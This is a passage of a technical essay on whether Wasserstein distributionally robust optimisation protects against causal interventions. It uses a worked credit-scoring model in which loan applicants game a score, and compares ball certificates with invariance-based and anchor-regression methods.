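# Wasserstein balls and causal interventions: when distributional robustness carries over, and where it fails for learned agents

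## The question, the definitions and a worked model

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and causal inference both deal with statistical models that have to work on data unlike their training data. DRO, which comes from statistics, operations research and control theory, picks the model with the best worst-case performance over a set of data distributions. In Wasserstein DRO, that set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance measures how much probability mass has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Causal inference describes changes in data by what caused them. It models the process behind the data as a system of equations, one per variable, and represents a change in the world as an intervention that replaces one or more of those equations.

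Both descriptions apply to credit scoring, where a lender fits a model to predict which borrowers will fall behind on their payments. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) uses a public dataset in which the outcome is a delinquency of 90 days or worse and the feature is utilisation, a person's balance on credit cards and personal credit lines divided by their total credit limit. Suppose that high utilisation goes with default in the lender's records, so the score penalises it, and that applicants find out and respond. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) gives the example of loan applicants who change their card usage to look more creditworthy, and *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that fear of such gaming is a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret. An applicant who pays off a card with money borrowed from a cousin lowers their utilisation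 but is about as likely to default as before. If many people do this, the correlation behind the score weakens.

The lender's own decisions can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, opens with the example of a bank that estimates an applicant has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which raises that risk further.

Suppose the lender used Wasserstein DRO to guard against shifts in the data. This guarantees that the score's average loss stays below a fixed bound on every distribution within a given distance of the training data. Does that bound still hold after applicants change their behaviour? More generally, does a bound over a Wasserstein ball also bound the loss after an intervention?

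### Loss, shift and distance

A data point Z = (X, Y) consists of features X and a target Y. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) penalizes the error that a model with parameters θ makes on Z; here it is the squared error, (Y − prediction)². The expected loss under a distribution P is the average of ℓ over points drawn from P. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution P of the training data and the distribution Q of the data in deployment. A low expected loss under P implies nothing about the expected loss under Q unless something limits how P and Q may differ, and the two research traditions disagree about what that limit should be.

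Wasserstein distance supplies a limit of one sort. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, describe it as the minimum cost of transporting the probability mass of one distribution to the places where the other has it. A transport plan states how much mass goes from each point z to each point z′. Formally it is a joint distribution for a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. The ground cost is the price of moving one unit of mass from z to z′, usually the ordinary distance between them or a power of it. Two versions matter most:

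- Wasserstein-1: W1(P, Q) is the smallest value, over all transport plans, of the average distance E‖Z − Z′‖.
- Wasserstein-2: W2(P, Q) is the square root of the smallest value, over all transport plans, of the average squared distance E‖Z − Z′‖².

Suppose a distribution P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and a distribution Q has half at 0 and half at 3. The optimal transport plan leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3, a distance of 2. So W1 = ½ × 2 = 1, and W2 = √(½ × 4) = √2, or about 1.41. Moving the mass at 0 to 3 and the mass at 1 to 0 would give an average distance of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, which is larger than the minimum that defines W1.

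The choice between W1 and W2 matters for squared error, as an example by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows. If all the mass starts at 0 and 1% of it moves to 10, the W1 distance is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the average of Z² rises from 0 to 1. If instead only 0.01% of the mass moves, but to 1,000, the W1 distance is still 0.1, while the average of Z² rises to 100. Moving smaller and smaller fractions of the mass further and further away can make that average arbitrarily large without increasing W1. The W2 distances in the two cases are 1 and 10, so a limit on W2 also limits the average of Z². For a model with squared loss on unbounded data, a finite worst case therefore requires W2 or something at least as strict.

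Someone also has to choose the ground cost. With several features, this means deciding how many points of utilisation count as the same distance as a thousand pounds of income. Different choices give different distances between the same two distributions.

With a distance in hand, the definition of DRO is short. Let A be a set of distributions, the ambiguity set. DRO chooses θ to minimise the largest expected loss over A:

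minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in A of E_Q[ℓ(Z; θ)].

In the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Wasserstein DRO takes A to be a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a chosen distance (the radius) of a reference distribution, usually the training sample. The maximum is then a certificate, meaning an upper bound on expected loss for every distribution in the ball.

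Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that certain other measures of divergence allow only distributions on the same values as the training data, whereas a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions on unobserved values. This is an advantage when applicants adapt to a credit score, because they may well end up with combinations of income and utilisation that appear nowhere in the lender's records.

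### Causal models and interventions

Nothing in the definition of a Wasserstein ball concerns the reason why data change. A structural causal model does contain that information. In the standard form, which Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use for people's responses to a decision rule, every variable has an equation

X_i := f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i),

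where the noise terms U_i are independent of one another and stand for everything that the model leaves out. The sign := marks a direction: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest as they were. Its effects then spread to whatever lies downstream. Interventions come in three kinds:

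- A hard intervention fixes a variable at a value, whatever its causes. A credit bureau that stops collecting utilisation and enters zero for everybody makes one.
- A shift intervention adds a constant to a variable and keeps its dependence on its causes. If all applicants pay £500 off their cards the day before the bureau takes its reading, the recorded balance undergoes a shift. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, build their method on this kind, because it allows for small, medium and large disturbances.
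- A soft intervention is any other change of mechanism, such as a bureau that begins to measure balances less precisely.

The interventional distribution is the distribution of the variables after an intervention. An intervention on the features leaves the equation for Y unchanged. If the noise in that equation is independent of Y's direct causes, the relation between Y and those causes stays the same under every such intervention. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) credits this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and links it to a newer result about the causal predictor, the best predictor of Y that uses only Y's direct causes. The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the features may be arbitrarily strong.

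### A worked model

Three variables are enough to show what is at stake:

- X1 := a noise term with variance 1
- Y := X1 + U
- X2 := Y + V

U and V each have variance 1 and are independent of X1 and of each other, and all three noise terms have mean zero. X1 is a cause of the target, and X2 is an effect of it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its method with this chain, using an adjustable noise variance for X1 and Y. Miller and colleagues use the same three equations with Gaussian noise. In the credit case, Y can stand for the depth of an applicant's financial trouble, X1 for a loss of income that causes it, and X2 for the card balance that builds up as a result, each measured from its average.

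Consider predictors of the form b1·X1 + b2·X2, with no intercept. Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the prediction error uncorrelated with both features. The averages it needs are E[X1²] = 1, E[X1·X2] = 1, E[X2²] = 3, E[X1·Y] = 1 and E[X2·Y] = 2, which give two equations:

- b1 + b2 = 1
- b1 + 3·b2 = 2

The solution is b1 = b2 = ½, so the least-squares predictor is (X1 + X2)/2. By the model's equations, this equals X1 + (U + V)/2. The error is therefore U − (U + V)/2 = (U − V)/2, and the mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = ½.

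The causal predictor uses X1 alone, with coefficient 1. Its error is U, so its mean squared error is 1, twice that of least squares. Ignoring X2 increases the error because X2 provides information about U that X1 does not contain. The difference X2 − X1 equals U + V, a noisy measurement of U, and least squares estimates U as half of this difference.

The least-squares weight on X2 depends on variances that can change. Arjovsky and colleagues calculate that if X1 and U have variance σ² while V's variance stays at 1, the weight is σ²/(σ² + 1), which is ½ in the case above and 10/11 when σ² is 10. The coefficient in the regression on X1 alone is 1 whatever the value of σ².

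Now shift X2 by a constant a, so that X2 := Y + V + a. The least-squares prediction moves by a/2, although Y has not moved at all. The error becomes (U − V − a)/2 and the mean squared error

½ + a²/4.

The causal predictor does not use X2, so its error stays at 1. The least-squares error reaches the same value when a²/4 = ½, or |a| = √2 ≈ 1.41. Least squares predicts better than the causal predictor for smaller shifts and worse for larger ones. Since X2 has a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73, the errors are equal at a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is not extreme. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where the feature and target share a hidden cause. Least squares has the lower error under small shifts of the feature, but its error grows with the shift, while the causal coefficient's error is constant.

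Other interventions on the same model give other results.

| Change to the model | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Error of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shift X2 by 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shift X2 by √2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift X2 by 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Set X2 to 0 (hard) | 1.25 | 1 |
| Replace X2 by Y + 3V (soft) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Shift X1 by 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shift Y by 4 | 4.5 | 17 |

Arjovsky and colleagues mention a hard intervention that sets X2 to a million. The least-squares error is then about 250 billion, and it has no upper bound over all such interventions. But the causal predictor does far worse than least squares in the last row of the table, where the intervention changes the equation for Y itself and the causal relation is no longer invariant.

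The rows for X1 and X2 show that a larger Wasserstein distance need not mean a larger error. Shifting X1 by 4 moves all three variables by 4, because the shift passes down the chain. With Euclidean distance as the ground cost, the distribution moves 4√3, or about 6.9, but the least-squares error does not change. Shifting X2 alone by 4 moves the distribution only 4 and multiplies the error by nine. A worst-case bound over a ball of radius 7 would cover both shifts, but it would also have to cover every other distribution in the ball.

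How people respond determines which of these rows describes a lender's future. Miller and colleagues call a response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the target, and improvement if it also makes the target better. In the worked model, gaming changes only X2, while improvement requires a change to X1. A lender cannot tell from the score alone which will occur. Miller and colleagues prove that even a score based only on X2 can lead to improvement if people find it easier to change X1 and X2 together than to change X2 alone.

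Recent work on lending makes both assumptions. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, customers game a credit model by changing their financial features, which resembles a shift of X2, until the model no longer works. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market with a shift resembling a change to X1, in which the deployed model changes the mix of high-risk and low-risk borrowers but not the probability of default at any given risk score.

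### Containment and continuity

Discussions of Wasserstein distance and causality tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the ball contains the interventional distribution. If it does, the certificate holds there, and nobody needs to know which equation changed. For a shift of X2 by a, every transport plan must move the average of X2 by a. Moving every point by a does this, so W1 and W2 both equal |a|. A ball of radius 2 around the training distribution therefore contains all shifts of X2 of size up to 2 and no larger ones. No finite radius contains every shift, and Christiansen and colleagues stress that interventions can produce test distributions that are far from the training distribution in any commonly used metric.

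The other question, about continuity, is whether two distributions that are close in Wasserstein distance imply similar causal effects. This matters to an analyst who uses a good estimate of the distribution to calculate what an intervention would do. *Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Distances for Causal Models* (Cheridito and Eckstein, 2023) shows that the average treatment effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between treating everybody and treating nobody, can differ by a fixed amount between two distributions even as the W1 distance between them shrinks to zero. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) finds a similar discontinuity in the lowest error that a predictor can reach using only the direct causes of its target.

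Answering one question does not answer the other. A ball can contain every interventional distribution that concerns a lender, which makes its certificate valid, and still contain pairs of nearly identical distributions with very different causal effects. Even if causal effects vary smoothly with the distance, the certificate does not cover an intervention that produces a distribution outside the ball.

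The literature offers four positions on how to obtain robustness to interventions:

- **A large enough ball.** If the radius is generous enough for the ball to contain the shifted distribution, the certificate holds whatever caused the shift.
- **The worst case over interventions.** Bühlmann and others in causal inference drop the ball and ask for the best predictor under a stated class of interventions, however far these carry the data.
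- **A ball shaped by the causal model.** Visentin and Cheridito, and likewise *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025), keep a transport distance but use causal structure to determine which distributions count as near.
- **The model as a source of the shift.** Perdomo and colleagues let the data distribution depend on the deployed model, so that the loss to control is the one on the data that the model itself brings about.

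## The case for a large enough Wasserstein ball

The simplest defence against interventions uses a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the shifted distribution, without modelling the interventions themselves. Defining the ball requires only a reference distribution, a ground cost and a radius. Causal methods require more, since, as Jakobsen (2021) points out in *Causality and Generalizability*, nobody can infer causal effects from observational data without assumptions that the data cannot refute.

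The order of moves in DRO also suits a lender whose applicants adapt. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a game in which the modeller commits to a model, then an opponent sees the model and picks the distribution. The certificate therefore covers applicants who study the score before they respond, as long as their response stays within the radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also argue against the best-known alternative, a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same values. Every distribution in such a ball around a training sample must put positive probability on each observed point, but a continuous distribution puts zero probability on any single point. So if incomes and balances vary continuously, the ball excludes the true distribution, whatever its radius. A large enough Wasserstein ball can include it,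 because moving probability short distances can turn a finite sample into a smooth distribution.

### The finite-sample guarantee

This property lets Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove a guarantee for finite samples. Let the training data be N independent draws from a distribution P over m variables, with m greater than 2, and suppose that extreme values under P are exponentially rare. For large enough N, a Wasserstein-1 ball around the sample contains P with probability at least 1 − β if its radius is

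ε_N = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/m),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on m and on how heavy the tails of P are. Whenever the ball contains P, the certificate bounds the expected loss of every model at once, so the lender can search through as many models as it likes without invalidating the bound.

The exponent 1/m makes this radius shrink slowly. With ten variables, halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the formula too pessimistic for practical use. In their simulations of a market with ten assets, the best radius shrank at roughly the rate 1/√N.

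The guarantee concerns sampling error, the gap between a finite sample and the distribution P that produced it. It assumes that future applicants also come from P. The triangle inequality extends the guarantee to shifts. If the sample is within ε_N of P, and the deployment distribution Q is within δ of P, then Q is within ε_N + δ of the sample, and a certificate at that radius holds for Q. But the training data determine only ε_N, and contain no information about δ because the shift it measures has not happened yet.

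Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draw the same distinction. A modeller who wants good performance on P should let the radius shrink as data accumulate, while one who wants robustness to shifts should keep it fixed. They observe that most guarantees for Wasserstein balls concern a shrinking radius.

### Two duality results

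How does a limit on distance become a limit on loss? The shortest route is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. The duality states that W1(P, Q) equals the largest value of E_Q[f] − E_P[f] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, it follows that

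E_Q[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E_P[ℓ(Z)] + L · W1(P, Q).

The inequality holds because, under any transport plan, the loss at each point changes by at most L times the distance that the point moves. Averaging over the best plan gives the bound. If only the features can move, the absolute error |Y − b·X| of a linear predictor with weights b has Lipschitz constant ‖b‖, the Euclidean length of b. For the least-squares weights (½, ½) in the worked model, ‖b‖ is about 0.71, so a shift within W1 distance 2 can raise the mean absolute error by at most 1.41. Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is tight for a convex loss on unbounded data, meaning that some distributions in the ball come arbitrarily close to it.

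Squared error becomes steeper without limit as the error grows, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It requires a more general result, strong duality. For a Wasserstein-2 ball of radius r around P, the worst expected loss equals

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λr² + E_P[ max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − Z‖²) ] }.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. For a given λ, the opponent moves each data point to wherever the loss minus this penalty is largest. Averaging these maximum values over the data and adding λr², the penalty at the ball's full radius, gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the best choice of λ makes the bound exact. This replaces a search over all distributions in the ball with a search over the single number λ and a separate maximisation for each data point.

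Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the Wasserstein-1 version to turn many DRO problems into convex programs of finite size, which standard software can solve. Kuhn and colleagues credit Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy, among others, with extending the duality to much more general data spaces. They also describe how Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi apply it to neural networks, where the maximisation over z′ is usually intractable. If λ is high enough and the cost is squared distance, the maximisation has a single peak that is easy to find. But a high λ corresponds to a small radius, so the method protects only against modest perturbations. Duchi and Namkoong warn that Wasserstein DRO is tractable only in restricted settings.

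### Robustness as regularisation

For linear regression, strong duality gives a formula simple enough to use by hand. Suppose again that only the features can move, which amounts to an infinite ground cost for moving Y. Write e = Y − b·X for the prediction error. Moving the features by Δ changes the error to e − b·Δ, so the opponent maximises (e − b·Δ)² − λ‖Δ‖². The maximum is e²λ/(λ − ‖b‖²) if λ exceeds ‖b‖², and for smaller λ it is infinite. Averaging over the data and minimising over λ gives

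worst root-mean-square error = training root-mean-square error + r‖b‖.

For the least-squares weights at radius 2, the minimising λ is ¾. The budget term is then ¾ × 4 = 3 and the average of the maxima is ½ × ¾/(¾ − ½) = 1.5, so the worst mean squared error is 4.5. The formula gives the same value, since √½ + 2√½ = 3√½, whose square is 4.5.

DRO with this ball is therefore ordinary regression plus a penalty on large weights. Statisticians call such penalties regularisation and have long used them to stop models from fitting noise. The ground cost determines the form of the penalty. If the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one feature, ‖b‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is the penalty used in the lasso, a standard method for selecting variables. Advocates of DRO say this explains why regularisation works so well, because it gives the best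 protection against a definite set of alternatives to the training data.

But a larger radius does not always produce a more cautious decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that in some problems, such as the newsvendor's choice of stock, the steepness of the loss is the same for every decision, and so the penalty is too. Increasing the radius then raises the certificate without changing the optimal decision.

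### Which interventions a ball contains

Whether a certificate covers an intervention depends on how far the intervention moves the data. In a linear structural causal model, we can calculate this exactly. If Z is the vector of variables, the model's equations are Z = BZ + noise, where the entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. Solving for Z gives Z = (I − B)⁻¹ × noise, where the inverse matrix sums the effects along every causal path. A shift intervention adds a vector d to the noise, so it adds (I − B)⁻¹d to Z.

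The distribution then moves by exactly the length of (I − B)⁻¹d in both W1 and W2. Every transport plan has to move the mean by this vector, so the distance cannot be smaller than its length, and moving every point by the vector attains that length. The same argument shows that shifting X2 by a moves the distribution by |a|, and it does not require Gaussian noise.

A hard intervention, by contrast, moves the distribution a W2 distance of at least the standard deviation of the variable it fixes, whatever the chosen value. In the worked model, fixing X2 at c forces every transport plan to move all values of X2 to c. X2 has mean zero and variance 3, so the average squared move is at least 3 + c². Moving X2 alone achieves this minimum, so the W2 distance is √(3 + c²). Even when c is X2's mean, the distance is √3, or about 1.73, because the intervention removes all of X2's spread.

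With Euclidean distance as the ground cost and all three variables free to move, a Wasserstein-2 ball of radius 2 contains the following interventions.

| Intervention | W2 distance | Inside radius 2 if |
|---|---|---|
| Shift X2 by a | \|a\| | \|a\| ≤ 2 |
| Shift Y by a | √2·\|a\| | \|a\| ≤ 1.41 |
| Shift X1 by a | √3·\|a\| | \|a\| ≤ 1.15 |
| Fix X2 at c | √(3 + c²) | \|c\| ≤ 1 |
| Replace X2 by Y + 3V | at most 2 | always |

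The bound in the last row comes from adding 2V to each value of X2, an average squared move of 4.

These distances depend on B. If Y's effect on X2 were 10 instead of 1, shifting Y by 1 would move the data by √101, or about 10, far outside a ball of radius 2. The certificate is valid without a causal graph, but to tell which interventions it covers, a lender needs to know how changes spread from one variable to the next.

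The ground cost matters just as much. If the target cannot move, as in the regression formula above, the ball contains no shift of X1 or Y, however small, because both change the average of Y and moving features cannot. The features-only ball suits gaming, where applicants change X2 and their financial trouble stays the same.

### The price at radius 2

Suppose the lender expects applicants to game the score by shifting X2 by up to 2, and therefore chooses a features-only ball of radius 2. The regression formula gives the certificate for any predictor. One candidate in the table below has weights (5/6, 1/6), so it relies mostly on the cause X1 and partly on X2.

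| Weights on (X1, X2) | Training error | Certificate at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (½, ½) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Compromise (5/6, 1/6) | 0.72 | 6.5 |
| Causal predictor (1, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| Always predict zero (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

All four certificates are correct, but they rank the predictors badly for the lender's purpose. The causal predictor ranks last, although its actual error stays at 1 when X2 shifts by 2, compared with 1.5 for least squares and 0.83 for the compromise. Predicting zero, which gives every applicant the same average score, ranks first.

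The distribution that attains the certificate explains the ranking. For least squares, the opponent adds V − U to both features of each applicant. X1 then becomes X1 + V − U, which has no correlation with Y = X1 + U. In the credit example, someone would have to falsify each applicant's record of lost income according to the hidden part of their financial trouble. Changing the equation for X1 cannot have this effect, because Y would change with X1. Bühlmann excludes such shifts by taking the worst case only over changes that leave the equation for Y intact. The ball includes them because they are close to the training data. The causal predictor does worst because the formula penalises the length of the weight vector, regardless of which features are causes.

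Predicting zero is the best choice in this ball. Starting from zero weights, a small weight vector of length t lowers the root-mean-square error by at most about t × √5/√2, or 1.58t, where √5 is the length of the vector of covariances (1, 2) between the features and Y, and √2 is the standard deviation of Y. The penalty adds rt, so above a radius r of about 1.58, using the features adds more penalty than it removes error. Any radius that covers even one hard intervention on X2 is at least 1.73, which makes the constant prediction optimal.

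Smaller radii do not move the solution towards the causal predictor either. At radius 1, the optimal weights are about (0.21, 0.35), with a certificate of 1.6. The weights have shrunk, but X2 now has more weight than X1 because its covariance with Y is twice as large. If X2 shifts by 1, the mean squared error is 0.86, worse than the 0.75 for plain least squares.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find a similar effect in investment. As the radius grows, their robust portfolio approaches an equal split between all assets, whatever the historical returns were.

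### Choosing the cost and the radius

A defender of the ball can reply that these results reflect a poor choice of transport cost and radius, both of which the modeller chooses. For example, the constant prediction comes out best only because the target Y cannot move. If moving Y has the same transport cost as moving the features, the penalty becomes r√(1 + ‖b‖²), and the certificates at radius 2 are about 10.0 for least squares, 11.7 for predicting zero and 14.7 for the causal predictor. With this cost, the constant prediction is no longer optimal at any radius.

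A better-informed transport cost helps more. If applicants can change X2 but not X1, the lender can make X1 immovable as well as Y. The penalty then applies only to the weight on X2, and the causal predictor's certificate falls from 9 to 1, which is the predictor's true error. This reply works, but anyone who makes it has to drop the claim that no causal knowledge is necessary, because the lender must know which variables people can change without changing the target. Deriving such costs from a causal graph is a separate position.

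The choice of radius is harder to defend. Since the theoretical formula is too conservative, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing it from the data, and they test several ways of doing so on their ten-asset market:

- **Holdout.** Fit the model at many radii on 80% of the data and keep the radius that performs best on the other 20%.
- **Cross-validation.** Repeat the holdout procedure on five different splits and average the chosen radii.
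- **Bootstrap.** Draw 50 new samples from the data with replacement, and take the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the loss on the left-out points in, say, 90% of them.

They ran 200 simulations at each of three sample sizes (30, 300 and 3,000 observations). At every size, performance on new data improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then got worse. Near that value, the share of simulations in which the certificate held rose sharply towards 100%. This is good evidence that a moderate radius corrects for a small sample.

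The result on the new data is not evidence about interventions, because those data came from the same distribution as the old. The same is true for a lender who uses any of these methods to choose a radius. If no applicant in the records had learned how the score works, no random split of the records can show how applicants respond once they do, and the chosen radius will reflect only sampling error.

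Duchi and Namkoong regard the right radius for real shifts as an open question, but they offer a heuristic. They split the data into deliberately dissimilar groups, for instance by the size of the loss or the value of the outcome, and choose the radius that does well across the groups. The differences within the data then stand in for differences between the data and the future. A lender could similarly hold out a recession year. Duchi and Namkoong work with divergence balls, which reweight the existing data instead of moving it, but the heuristic also applies to Wasserstein balls. They acknowledge that when such groups can be identified, the causal methods of Bühlmann, Meinshausen and colleagues can use them directly, and that a worst case over a whole ball is more conservative.

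## The case for taking the worst case over interventions

A lender with records from several regions, years or credit bureaus has some evidence of how its data can change. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann, Nicolai Meinshausen, Dominik Rothenhäusler and their colleagues use such evidence to choose the distributions over which they take the worst case. They model shifts as interventions and use the differences between groups of training data to find which variables change. Rothenhäusler and colleagues estimate this set of distributions from the data, whereas in standard DRO the modeller fixes it in advance.

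The argument against a ball is partly geometric. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, point out that real shifts often run in particular directions, whereas a ball extends equally far in every direction. They want a set that extends further in those directions than in others.

### Invariance

An environment is a group of data collected under the same conditions, such as data from one country or one block of years. A set of features is invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment.

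Haavelmo observed that the direct causes of Y form an invariant set as long as the environments don't change Y's equation and its noise is independent of the causes. In the worked model, {X1} is therefore invariant, but {X1, X2} is not once X2 shifts.

Much work on distribution shift assumes covariate shift, meaning that the conditional distribution of Y given all the features stays the same. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) assumes only that the conditional distribution of Y given some subset of the features stays the same. A modeller can test this invariance across the training environments but not in an environment that has not yet occurred. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept this limit, and believe that any nontrivial guarantee for unseen environments requires some such assumption.

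### The minimax theorem

Let X_S be the direct causes of Y and X_N the other features. The causal predictor f* gives, for each value of X_S, the prediction with the lowest expected loss. For squared error this is the conditional mean of Y, and for absolute error it is the conditional median. Now consider all distributions that satisfy two conditions:

- Y has the same conditional distribution given X_S as in training.
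- X_S takes only values that occur in training.

Nothing restricts X_N or how often each value of X_S occurs. By the theorem, no predictor has a lower worst-case loss over this set than f*, even if it uses every feature.

To prove it, take any rival predictor f and any distribution Q in the set.

1. Construct a new distribution Q′ by keeping the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q, but drawing X_N independently of both. The relation between Y and its causes has not changed, so Q′ is also in the set.
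2. Under Q′, X_N contains no information about Y. For any fixed value of X_N, the rival is just a function of X_S, and f* does at least as well as any such function. Averaging over X_N, the rival's loss under Q′ is at least that of f*.
3. Since f* ignores X_N, its loss is the same under Q′ as under Q.

So for every Q, the set contains a distribution on which the rival does at least as badly as f* does on Q. The rival's worst case is therefore no better than f*'s.

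In the worked model, Q′ corresponds to a bureau that mixes up its customers' files, so X2 still has a variance of 3 but comes from a different customer. The least-squares predictor's error becomes X1/2 + U − X2/2, with a mean square of ¼ + 1 + ¾ = 2. The causal predictor's mean squared error remains 1.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the theorem for squared error. Visentin and Cheridito extended it to general losses and added the second condition, which they note the earlier theorem also needs. The condition is needed because training data may cover only part of a variable's range. If X1 lies between −1 and 1 in all the lender's records, a predictor that returns X1 inside this range and a million outside it has the lowest possible training loss among functions of X1, but it fails badly when an intervention moves X1 to 3. The linear version of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming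 the relation between Y and its causes is a straight line, so the training data determine it everywhere.

The case for the causal predictor also covers average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider environments in which the strength of Y's effect on a feature such as X2 varies at random around zero. They prove that the invariant predictor's average error in new environments is then no larger than that of least squares on the pooled data. If the effect varies around some other value, the same holds once the variation is large enough.

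### Finding the causes

The theorem helps only a modeller who knows which features are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction as a way to find them. The method tests every subset of the features for invariance across the training environments, then keeps the features common to all the subsets that pass. As Bühlmann explains, everything it keeps is a direct cause with a probability that the user sets, such as 95%. This holds even if the environments do not differ, but the method may then miss causes.

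Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want good predictions more than a list of causes, so they choose the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out data. The two methods often disagree in the worked model when there is plenty of data.

| What shifts between environments | Subsets that pass | Invariant causal prediction keeps | Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Nothing | X1 and X2 |
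| X1 only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| X2 only | The empty set, {X1} | Nothing | X1 |
| X1 and X2 | {X1} | X1 | X1 |

The second row describes a lender whose regions differ only in job losses. Choosing features by predictive error keeps the card balance in the score, because the balance has not yet shifted in any region without a change in financial trouble. When only X2 shifts, Y has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes the test and invariant causal prediction finds no causes. The two methods both select X1 alone only if both features shift.

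### Shifts of limited size

The minimax theorem allows interventions of any strength. Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard this as too conservative for most purposes, since real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large. Suppose, then, that applicants can shift X2 by at most A. With weights b1 and b2, the prediction error is

(1 − b1 − b2)·X1 + (1 − b2)·U − b2·V − b2·a,

and its mean square is (1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + b2² + b2²a². The worst shift is |a| = A. Setting b1 = 1 − b2 removes the first term, and minimising the rest over b2 gives

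b1 = (1 + A²)/(2 + A²) and b2 = 1/(2 + A²), with a worst error of (1 + A²)/(2 + A²).

At A = 2 the weights are 5/6 and 1/6, the same compromise listed among the candidates for the ball of radius 2. The table compares the certificates for that ball with the worst errors over these shifts.

| Weights on (X1, X2) | Ball certificate at radius 2 | Worst error over shifts of X2 up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise (5/6, 1/6) | 6.5 | 0.83 |
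| Causal predictor (1, 0) | 9 | 1 |
| Least squares (½, ½) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Always predict zero (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Predicting zero, which has the best certificate, has the largest worst error. The optimal weights also move apart as the modeller guards against more.

| Largest shift, or radius of the ball | Best weights against shifts of X2 | Best weights in the features-only ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
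| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.21, 0.35) |
| 2 | (0.83, 0.17) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.94, 0.06) | (0, 0) |
| No limit | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

A shift of X2 affects the error only through its coefficient, b2, so guarding against larger shifts reduces b2 and makes the predictor rely more on X1. The Wasserstein ball's penalty instead reduces the coefficients on both variables.

The lender may underestimate A. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor optimised for a set of interventions has a worst-case error no higher than the causal predictor's if the real interventions lie inside that set, but can do worse than the causal predictor if they do not. In the worked model, the weights chosen for A still have a lower error than the causal predictor for shifts larger than A, up to √(2 + 2A²), which is about 3.2 when A is 2.

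The form of the intervention matters as well as its size. If applicants in deeper hidden trouble conceal more of their balance, so that X2 := Y + V − 2U, X2 moves by an average squared distance of 4, as it does under a constant shift of 2, and the equation for Y is unchanged. But the compromise's error rises to 1.39, above the causal predictor's 1, and the error of least squares rises to 2.5. A Wasserstein ball of radius 2 in which only X2 can move covers this behaviour, with a certificate of 1.40 for the compromise and 1 for the causal predictor. The causal predictor is optimal in such a ball at every radius from 1 upwards. The compromise's advantage over the causal predictor depends on the assumption that all applicants game by a similar amount.

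### Anchor regression

In practice, nobody hands the lender a list of the variables that will shift. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, learns the directions from an anchor: an observed variable that influences the others but that none of them influences, such as the region or bureau a record comes from. For a categorical anchor, write e = Y − b·X for the prediction error and ē for its average within the record's group. With all variables measured from their averages, anchor regression chooses b to minimise

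E[(e − ē)²] + γ·E[ē²].

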